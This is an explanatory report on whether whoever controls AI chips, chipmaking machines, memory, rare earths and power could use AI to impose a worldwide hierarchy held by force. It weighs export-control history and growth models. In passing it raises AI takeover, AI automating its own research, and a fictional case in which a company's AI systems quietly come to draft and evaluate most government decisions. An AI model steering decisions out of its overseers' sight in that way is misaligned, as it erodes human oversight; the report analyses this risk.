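# Could control of scarce resources through AI produce a global hierarchy held by force?

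## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on very large amounts of electricity and on inputs that only a few suppliers can provide, above all specialised chips. Some researchers and heads of AI companies worry that whoever controls those inputs could use AI to subordinate most of the world and keep it that way by force. This worry combines old questions about trade dependence, military power and the history of empires with a newer question about what happens to political power once machines can do most of the work that people do.

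In one version of the scenario, a bloc of allied states in the 2030s has the best AI systems, most of the world's advanced chip factories and enough power stations to supply its data centres, and it stops selling chips to anyone outside. AI takes over the research that improves AI, then most office work, then, using robots, much of manufacturing and mining. The bloc's economy grows several times faster than any other, and after perhaps fifteen years it produces more than the rest of the world combined. Outsiders run their banks and hospitals on the bloc's software and have little to sell it apart from minerals and land. The bloc tells them what they may build, what they must hand over and who may travel. If a government refuses, the bloc first cuts off its AI services. If it still refuses, the bloc sends automated drones, so no pilot or soldier has to agree to the mission. The same machines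 then police the streets. Two generations later, nobody under this order has found a way out of it.

The dates and numbers in that story are illustrative, but its weapons are close to those described in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. He imagines swarms of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen, and he compares a country without equivalent AI to mice at war with humans. He writes that this military power, combined with AI surveillance at home, leads to the possibility of "a global totalitarian dictatorship".

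### What the scenario assumes about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI able to do essentially all the work that people can do. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI more loosely as AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work, and finds it plausible that AGI in this sense could emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. The scenario requires AGI in the stricter sense because it also depends on physical work, such as mining minerals and patrolling streets.

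Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. It matters here because an AI workforce can grow only as fast as the hardware it runs on.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) describes how this could happen. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Once AI systems can do that research, a company can run many copies at once and add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who then help to build better successors. Years of progress might shrink to months. The paper's signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and senior scientists at OpenAI and Microsoft, think this feedback could overcome the usual obstacles. But they accept that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation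 and diminishing returns to research could slow the explosion or prevent it, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on the paper.

The last term is decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in 2014 for a lead large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the lead required changes over time, since a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that now. It also says that dominating others may take much more than being able to destroy them. For example, two nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other doesn't let either one give the other orders.

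In late 2026 AI is still some way short of all this, though the gap is closing fast in AI research. GovAI's paper cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. It also cites OpenAI's report in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies were describing their own products, and research done on a computer is easier to automate than running a copper mine or controlling an occupied city. Amodei notes that the drone war in Ukraine is not yet fully autonomous.

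### Four tests for the outcome

Many hierarchies don't rely on force, so the outcome needs to be defined narrowly enough that the claim could be false. In this report, it means a hierarchy that meets four conditions. It is worldwide and covers most of humanity. Those at the top set the terms, and those below can neither leave the hierarchy nor change its terms. It is maintained by force, or by the threat of force or deprivation, rather than by payment or consent. Finally, it lasts at least longer than the people who set it up.

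The coercion test is the least clear-cut. A supplier that charges a high price for AI services is trading, but one that threatens to switch off another country's hospitals unless it rewrites its laws is coercing. Much ordinary diplomacy falls between these, and people will reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

Ordinary inequality fails this test, and usually the ranking test too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a survey of 272 experts that covers this milder kind of risk, in which AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups and widens inequality. Some participants commented on the weight of ten companies, now mainly AI companies, in the S&P 500 index of American shares, and on the lead that AI infrastructure gives the global north over the global south. Both trends could go much further and poorer countries could still refuse a deal.

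An alliance led by consent is not a hierarchy held by force, however unequal it is, as long as its members really can leave. Economic size alone doesn't meet the definition either. Forethought's piece explores how one country might outgrow all the others without acting aggressively towards any of them. That country would have a powerful means of coercion but would not yet have used it.

A dictatorship in one country is not a global hierarchy, but several dictatorships at once are harder to classify. Amodei worries that even with a balance of power, the world could split into rival autocratic spheres, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each with its own AI and each very difficult for its own population to overthrow. This falls outside the definition because no single ranking would cover the world. However, for most people living in it, the difference from a global hierarchy might be slight,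 and it would be easier to bring about because no sphere would need to defeat the others.

Finally, this scenario differs from a takeover by AI systems, which would put no humans on top, although many scenarios would mix human and AI power. AI can shift power among people even when it behaves exactly as its operators intend, a case that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats under concentration of power. A hierarchy with humans on top therefore presupposes that someone has learned to make very capable AI obey at least its owners. That assumption could be false, and rulers who doubted it might hesitate to hand their army to machines.

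### The wider worry

A global hierarchy held by force is a special case of extreme power concentration, a future in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes this broader concern in *Extreme power concentration* (2025). She wrote the article for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose careers with the world's problems in mind.

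She starts from the fact that power today is very unequal but still spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Big projects also need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. If AI can do the work, organisers no longer have to win those people over, and most people's labour, the one valuable thing nobody could take from them, loses its value. Owners can also turn money into labour much faster, because with enough compute they can run more copies of an AI. Most of the gains go to whoever has the best systems.

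Hadshar sees three routes to extreme concentration of power, which she expects to work together. People might use AI to seize institutions, as in a coup. Some might become so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain them. Or the public might lose its ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. In her fictional example, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the US government responds by pulling all American AI development into a classified council. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. Apex's executives could by then dictate terms to other nations, but they don't need to, because their AI systems draft and evaluate most of the proposals the council sees.

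The best-known general account of the worry involves very little open force. Hadshar said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that she was mainly imagining softer kinds of power than robot armies, such as strategic deals and campaigns to turn the public against opponents. Someone could accept her whole argument and still doubt that anyone will rule the world by force. She also calls the economic routes quite speculative, thinks AI abilities might hit a ceiling, and expects people with power today to resist newcomers if they can see what is happening. She said in the interview that if AI stayed at its present level forever, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about extreme concentration.

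*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines a term that had been used loosely. The definition requires acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. AI must let a single actor or small group acquire enough power, of any kind, to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". A global hierarchy held by force would meet this definition, but so would an entrenched order in which a majority loses its say through censorship and persuasion, which could happen with hardly any violence.

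### Five conditions

For the narrower claim to come true, five things have to hold.

1. Someone controls scarce inputs. The input must be a chokepoint, meaning that few suppliers control it and others cannot replace it quickly. Chips are an obvious candidate. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. That is five companies based in two jurisdictions, so even these shares do not put the whole supply in one pair of hands.

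2. The resulting lead grows instead of fading. Being first often brings a temporary gain, which rivals wear away by buying, copying or stealing the technology. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) is an attempt to tell such gains apart from leads that feed on themselves, on the thought that AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in this respect.

3. The leader can compel other states. Wealth alone does not settle this. Forethought deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use military means to stop one country from pulling ahead, and they might well try. The signatories of the September paper, as InfoCom reports, think that even the prospect of a decisive advantage could provoke international conflict.

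4. It can rule those below by force, without their cooperation. Making a government sign something is much easier than running its country for decades. Amodei argues that current autocracies depend on humans to carry out their orders, that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be, and that AI would remove those limits. The machines for this don't exist yet. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus, whom 80,000 Hours cites, gave a 30% chance that any G20 country would field even one fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030.

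5. The order lasts. Concentrated power is not permanent by default, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts the burden of proof in the right place: anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Hadshar's explanation is that strikes lose their bite when nobody needs human labour, that AI could carry on a dictator's values after the dictator dies, and that a sole world power has no outside enemies.

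These conditions reinforce each other. A growing lead makes compulsion easier, and a leader that can compel others can take the mines or factories it lacked at the start. The five conditions are therefore not independent, so multiplying their individual probabilities would not give the probability that all five hold.

### Who might be on top

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), almost all global power could, in the extreme case, end up with a single country, company or person. Which conditions are hard to meet depends on which of these would hold the power.

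A state already has an army, a tax system and recognised borders, which help it meet the third condition. Amodei is most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies. He is the chief executive of an AI company and wants the United States to stop selling chips to China, so readers may give his ranking less weight, though it does include his own industry.

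A bloc can meet the first condition more easily because the chip industry already spans several allied countries. The second and fifth conditions are harder for a bloc, because every member has to keep the technology from leaking and any member could defect. Amodei's own remedy is a coalition of democracies that achieves predominance in powerful AI and uses it to contain autocracies. As described, that coalition looks a lot like the bloc in the opening scenario. They would differ in how the coalition used its position and whether outsiders could ever join on equal terms.

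A company with the best AI may still have no territory. Amodei notes that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and that much of what they would need to do would be illegal. A government can also seize the data centres on its soil. The third condition therefore seems almost impossible for a company to meet unless it first gains control of a state, either openly or, as Apex does, by becoming indispensable to one.

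A small group inside a state has to meet the fourth condition at home, against its own compatriots, before it can use the country's lead against anyone else. Hadshar thinks a power grab in the United States or China could become world dominance if that country also led in AI. A smaller ruling group also needs more from AI to meet the fourth condition. A nation of several hundred million can staff an occupation with its own citizens and use machines only to make up the shortfall, while a few dozen people ruling nearly everyone alive need AI to supply almost all the soldiers, police and clerks.

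## Which inputs are scarce and who can cut them off

The first of the five conditions is control of a chokepoint. Whether an input is one depends on four things:

1. Share: how much of the supply comes from one company or one country.
2. Substitution: how well buyers could manage with something else, such as older chips or more efficient software.
3. Replacement time: how long buyers would need to build a supply of their own.
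4. Authority: whether one body can order a cut-off and make the suppliers obey.

A supplier has to pass all four tests. A large share of supply gives a supplier little leverage if there are good substitutes, and buyers can cover a six-month gap from their stocks. If five governments have to agree on a cut-off, the buyer can block it by winning over one of them.

### Six inputs

The best public estimates of who has AI chips come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Five American companies owned over 70%, with Google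 alone owning around a quarter. Stead and Hobbs attributed a similar share to just three companies, but Epoch AI's count reaches that share only when Meta and Oracle are included.

Supply is concentrated too. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, estimates that Nvidia made about half of the AI chips now installed and that its chips provide up to two thirds of the total computing capacity. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's figures, the standard ones for rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets.

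| Input | Largest share | Substitutes | Time to replace | Who can order a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia, up to two thirds of installed capacity (Bruegel) | Weaker Chinese chips; rented or smuggled ones | For China, beyond 2030 (Epoch AI) | The US government, if Taiwan keeps cooperating |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | Older machines, at higher cost | Probably many years | The Dutch government, under US pressure |
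| Memory for AI chips | Two South Korean companies and one American, nearly all | Chinese memory, in short supply | For China, probably beyond 2030 | Seoul and Washington |
| Data-centre power | No dominant supplier | Gas, nuclear, solar and others | One to several years | Each government, on its own territory |
| Rare earths for magnets | China, 60% of mining and 91% of refining in 2024 (The National) | Stockpiles, weaker magnets | Years | The Chinese government |
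| Robots and factories | China has the largest manufacturing base, but many countries make robots | Other makers; for now, human workers | Years | Nobody, for the world as a whole |

The first three rows belong to a single supply chain. Nvidia designs its chips in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on Dutch machines, and the finished products use South Korean memory. Losing any of these inputs stops production, so the United States can't control the chip supply alone. When it wanted to keep chipmaking equipment from China, it needed Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their own export rules. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, describes all three countries' rules and notes that the Dutch company ASML has restricted exports to China of its high-end lithography machines, which print circuits using ultraviolet light.

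Memory may be a tighter constraint on China than processors. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it running. According to Epoch AI, this memory is the main bottleneck in production at Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and Chinese memory factories won't expand fast enough for Huawei to catch Nvidia by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028.

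Electricity limits how fast an AI leader can grow, but gives it little hold over anyone else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months. It projects that the largest could need 9 gigawatts by 2030 and that power will be the main limit on further growth. But a country short of electricity can build power stations, and no foreign government can forbid it to. The nearest thing to a global energy cut-off this year was the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz during the war in Iran. Epoch AI judged in April that even a long closure probably wouldn't derail the build-up of compute, though it could slow data centres and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

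China's position is strongest in physical capital. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argues that Chinese factories generate industrial data as they adopt AI, and that freely available models let them do this with less compute. China may therefore gain an advantage in AI for manufacturing even if chip controls succeed. Nobody can cut off the world's supply of robots today, but a country that built nearly all of them might be able to.

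### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States stopped the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. The rule restricted chips based on their arithmetic performance and their bandwidth, the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These roughly matched the arithmetic performance of the originals, with just enough bandwidth removed to stay legal, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. A year later Washington restricted those as well. It also extended the controls to countries in the Middle East and to Chinese companies' overseas branches, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

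The next gap came from American politics. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it, but did not formally replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that this remote access made up 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

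Smuggling was at least as important. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, serves as a common unit of compute. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute. The range is very wide because smugglers don't report their shipments.

The United States then relaxed the ban. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about 18 months behind the company's best, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into the export rules in January. Officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia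 To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

This time the limits came from Beijing, which told Chinese companies to buy the H200 only in special circumstances, such as university research, although they had ordered about 2 million of them for 2026. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists several possible motives, including support for domestic chipmakers, security fears and bargaining with Washington. The restriction evidently wasn't total. By the end of May 2026 US officials had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October.

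In mid-November 2026 the US government tightened the rules again. Data-centre operators anywhere now need a licence to lease large amounts of restricted computing power to Chinese companies, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one or drop the customer. Exports to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, also need licences. On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping even its licensed chips to China, but did not say why or for how long (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). Some Chinese developers have since lengthened the gap between model releases from six months to a year or more, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German stock-market report that relays other outlets' coverage.

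China has repeatedly found ways around the controls within months, but four years later it still can't make comparable chips in comparable numbers. Huawei's most powerful chip delivers roughly half the performance of the H100, and Epoch AI expects the company to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also projects that the computing power Huawei produces will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even under assumptions that favour Huawei. These are forecasts, though, and Huawei has just announced that its next chip will be ready three quarters ahead of schedule.

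The United States mainly lost sales and future leverage from this. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to about zero by November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on rated performance. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, defended the H200 sales by arguing that Chinese companies that depend on American chips have less reason to develop their own. His critics reply that the chips strengthen China in the meantime. Both may be right, because a cut-off works only while the target depends on the supply, and it gives the target a strong reason to end that dependence.

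### China's rare-earth licences

China used its own chokepoint in April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, when it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made from them. Foreign makers of cars, wind turbines and missile guidance systems need these metals. By September exports had fallen for three months in a row, which Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), a Romanian news report, attributes to the restrictions.

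On 9 October China announced much wider controls. A company in any country would need Chinese permission to export a product if Chinese rare-earth material made up more than 0.1% of it, and China would refuse permission for exports to military users. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. Three weeks later he met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and on 7 November China suspended the October rules for a year.

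In return, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods and suspended its Affiliates Rule, which applied US export controls to foreign subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on a US trade blacklist. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, shows that officials suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, only six weeks after issuing it. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the US and Chinese suspensions as parallel steps.

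The truce has held so far through short extensions. On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of the October rules to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Two weeks later it extended, until 27 January, the suspension of a separate December 2024 ban on sending the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), points out that the general licence requirement for these minerals and the ban on exports for American military use remain. The deal also left in place the April 2025 licences for the seven rare earths.

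American industry has adapted slowly. When the truce began, Western governments were paying to build refineries and restart old ones, but Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) predicted that no project for gallium and similar metals would reach scale within a year. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary was still pressing Beijing to "fully and immediately" keep its Busan promises, and the US trade representative named rare earths among the shortfalls. This pressure suggests that the United States still depended on Chinese supply.

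Washington kept its best chips out of China, Beijing kept its licence requirements for rare earths, and each suspended only its latest escalation. Losing rare earths hurts sooner than losing chips. A factory without magnets stops within weeks, so China got a concession within a month of its October announcement. A country cut off from advanced chips can keep using the ones it has, and falls behind over years. Rare earths therefore give more leverage in a single negotiation, but chips matter more if power in ten years depends on AI. China is the weaker party in chips. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain.

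So a leading country can't establish a global hierarchy just by stopping chip sales and waiting. It would first have to replace whatever its targets could withhold in return. The United States would mainly need its own rare-earth refining, while China would need its own chipmaking machines and memory. The American task looks easier, because refining is an old industry that left the country over cost and pollution, whereas no company outside the Netherlands sells a machine like ASML's.

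### Weaponized interdependence

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the standard account of this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They pointed out that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users connect to whatever most others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments. Many people had expected economic globalisation to spread power out rather than concentrate it in this way, since countries that trade with one another all have something to lose.

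The state also needs institutions that can order a cutoff and enforce it. A government may have a hub on its soil but lack the laws or officials to use it. The United States built its export-control system over decades. China's October 2025 rules closely followed the American model, including its claim of authority over goods that foreigners make abroad.

Chips fit the theory well, and the November 2026 rule combines both effects. Data centres that want a licence have to disclose their customers, and those with the wrong customers lose their supply. Nvidia has also built optional software that could show which country a chip is operating in, but it has opposed a bill that would make such checks compulsory. If Congress passes the bill, the US government could learn where much of the world's new AI compute is, which it would need to know to enforce a cut-off strictly.

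A bank cut off from SWIFT loses access at once, but a chip keeps working after its seller turns hostile. Refusing to sell chips therefore limits the growth of a buyer's computing power without removing what the buyer already has. AI services run in the leader's own data centres would be closer to SWIFT, because the leader could end them within the hour.

### What four years without chips would do

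The effect of a cut-off depends mostly on how long the target needs to replace the input. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. If a leader and a target start with equal computing performance, and the leader's whole stock grows at that rate for four years while the target's stays flat, the leader ends up with about 39 times as much (2.5⁴).

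If the target can replace the input in two years, the leader's advantage reaches only about sixfold, up from 2.5-fold after one year. Halving the replacement time from four years to two cuts the final ratio by more than four fifths, which is why a credible domestic chip programme is so valuable to a country under threat.

If the target grows at the same 2.5-fold annual rate as the leader once the cut-off ends, the leader stays 39 times ahead. Even if the target grew fourfold a year, it would need almost eight years to catch up. On these assumptions, each year of cut-off takes nearly two years to make up.

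Real cut-offs leak, which makes them much less effective. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected China to reach the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and to add about 1.3 million in 2027, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen*. That is roughly 1.8-fold growth in a year. If China kept up that rate while the leader grew 2.5-fold a year, the ratio between them would widen about fourfold over four years. That is serious, especially as the United States already has about seven times as much compute as China, but it is a tenth of the widening that a perfect cut-off would produce.

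The 39-fold figure may also be too high for the leader, because it applies the growth of the largest individual machines to a whole country. If power needs kept doubling every 13 months, the leader would have to find about 13 times as much electricity for its top machines by the end. Having 39 times the chips also doesn't make AI 39 times as useful, since rivals can still copy methods and run open models that trail the best.

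### The bottlenecks of middle powers

The scenario would put nearly every country other than the United States and China at the bottom of the hierarchy. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that some of these countries have more bargaining power than they use. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories, South Korea has high-bandwidth memory, and Japan makes other chip factory equipment. If they acted together, they could trade these supplies to the United States for a guaranteed share of the finished chips. They could also threaten to limit supply or, in the extreme, to sell to China.

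Leicht also sees bottlenecks further down the supply chain. When an AI system designs a new drug, someone still has to test and manufacture it. Europeans, South Koreans and Japanese are good at this work, and Leicht thinks a factory that can try out an AI's suggestions and feed back the results may be almost as hard to build as the AI itself. He also suggests that a government that gets a gigawatt of data centre capacity running within one to two years could ask an AI company in return to sell its best models there on the same terms as in the United States.

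Leicht doubts much of this himself. Each side depends on the other, but unequally, because the United States could cut off an ally much more easily than the ally could respond in kind. The United States can also retaliate in unrelated areas, for example by imposing tariffs or withholding intelligence from Europeans worried about Ukraine. It may find replicating a foreign factory at home simpler, and American investors may buy the factory before its owners realise what it is worth.

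He is most doubtful about the coalition, which he predicts won't happen. He estimates that a joint project by allied democracies to build their own leading AI model would cost around $500 billion over four years, and expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion with every six months of delay. The project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's current-generation chips, which the United States might refuse to sell. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be tempted to stay out and rely on their own relations with Washington.

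I̶n̶ terms of the four-part test, ASML passes on share, substitution and replacement time, and its difficulty is authority.

The Dutch government can legally stop a shipment, but it may not dare to, because the Netherlands is a small country that relies on American protection. Even an unused veto gives the leader a reason to court the country that holds it, and a leader that bullied all its suppliers at once would give them a reason to form the coalition they now avoid. The middle powers will lose this leverage once the leader can make the machines and memory itself, and AI that is good at engineering would help it do so sooner.

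### Market share is not the power to cut off

A large market share does not by itself give a company the power to cut off supply, though the two are often confused. Google owns around a quarter of the world's AI compute, several times as much as all Chinese companies together, but a customer it turned away could go to Amazon or Microsoft. The US government has authority over all three companies, so it can cut other countries off in a way that Google alone cannot.

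Market shares can also mislead about who can cut off supply. China mines 60% of the rare earths used in magnets but does 91% of the refining, so much of the ore mined elsewhere has to go there too. A list of chip manufacturers by market share would leave out ASML, which makes no chips but supplies the machines used to make them.

A market share also reflects what buyers do while the cheapest supplier is willing to sell. If that supplier refuses, they pay more, accept worse products, break the law or build their own. Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips. The American controls have left Chinese developers short of compute and probably slowed them down, but they are still training models on chips they bought under licence, rented abroad, smuggled in or got from Huawei.

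## Whether an early lead in AI grows or fades

A chip cut-off can put a country ahead, but the second condition requires its lead to keep growing, and technological leads have often shrunk. In the 20th century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods because they could adopt technologies that others had already invented. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in August 2025 that AI might reverse this pattern. He calls the argument speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively, but he spells out each step, which makes it easier to see where it could fail.

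### Growth that speeds itself up

In recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Growth at a steady percentage a year is exponential, and it doesn't change the relative sizes of countries that grow at the same rate. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both grow by 2% a year for a century, it will still be about eight times as large.

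Davidson thinks AGI would end this, because a country could then turn its output into workers. Today a company can reinvest its income in machines, but it can't manufacture people to run them. With AGI and good robots, it could buy chips and robots that do more work and earn the money for still more chips and robots. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger, which is known as superexponential growth. Davidson uses this equation for it:

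Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, and t is the number of years that have passed. The growth rate at any moment equals a constant, k, times current output, so an economy that is twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, its rivals together start with 40, and k is 1/3000 per year.

| Year | Leader's output | Rivals' output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Rivals' growth rate |
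|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 100 | 55 | 65% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| 40 | 300 | 86 | 78% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 49 | 3,000 | 115 | 96% | 100% | 3.8% |

The rivals in this example follow the same path as the leader, 25 years later. That delay matters little when the leader grows by 2% a year, but it leaves the rivals very far behind once the leader doubles its output every year.

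The equation gives infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so real growth would have to level off before then. Davidson's argument still holds if it does. He calculates that a leader with 50% more output than its rival is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the rival.

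Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all the work that people do, and finds that output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. Using AI for science keeps growth going even if the population shrinks, but growth never becomes explosive. This result depends partly on Restrepo's assumption that the growth of compute is given, whereas in Davidson's feedback loop, output is used to buy more compute.

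A country could also pull ahead of the others in Restrepo's model. If output rises in line with compute, a country whose compute grows faster than everyone else's will produce a larger share of world output each year, even if its growth rate never rises. Control of the chip supply therefore matters in both models.

### Four objections to Davidson's argument

The example above leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely with one another grow more like a single economy, so if the United States has 25% of world output and tries to grow without the others, the countries producing the other 75% can outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. He thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise would give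 the United States about 70%. But Britain's rise took four centuries and started from 1%, and a small share is much easier to multiply than a large one.

A bloc could get there sooner. On Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce 50.5% of world output, a majority so thin that the bloc would lose it if even Australia left.

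Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out for itself how to build ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

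How long a leader would take to recover from a break in trade depends heavily on when the break comes. In the 60/40 example, a leader that lost two thirds of its output in year 0 would need 100 years to recover. In year 40 it would need 20 years, and in year 49 only two. A leader therefore has a strong reason to keep trading until late in the process, and trade spreads technology.

Davidson finds this spread, or diffusion, the most convincing objection. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who pay for access to an AI system can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works. To prevent this, a government would have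 to ban sales that are very profitable for its own companies.

Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if American companies have by far the best AI, because most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials would still be elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell AI services to manufacturers in countries such as Germany, where human workers would follow the AI's instructions and build the first advanced robots in existing factories. Those robots would build the next generation, also in Germany.

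The last objection Davidson considers is that a bloc's success would set a precedent for splitting the bloc itself. If 51 out of 100 equally rich people can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson replies that some would take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do, and that AI might make binding promises possible. He puts more weight on two other replies. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop part of it from breaking away. The reply about government is stronger, because a bloc would have to keep its ideology for as long as the hierarchy lasted.

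Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is that a group of American allies extends today's export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also succeed, because obedient AI systems could run the government and block the sales that spread technology. The United States as it is now, with competing companies and a public that values free trade with other democracies, would find it much harder. Davidson is still unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader's share below 90%.

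### Whether copying could keep up

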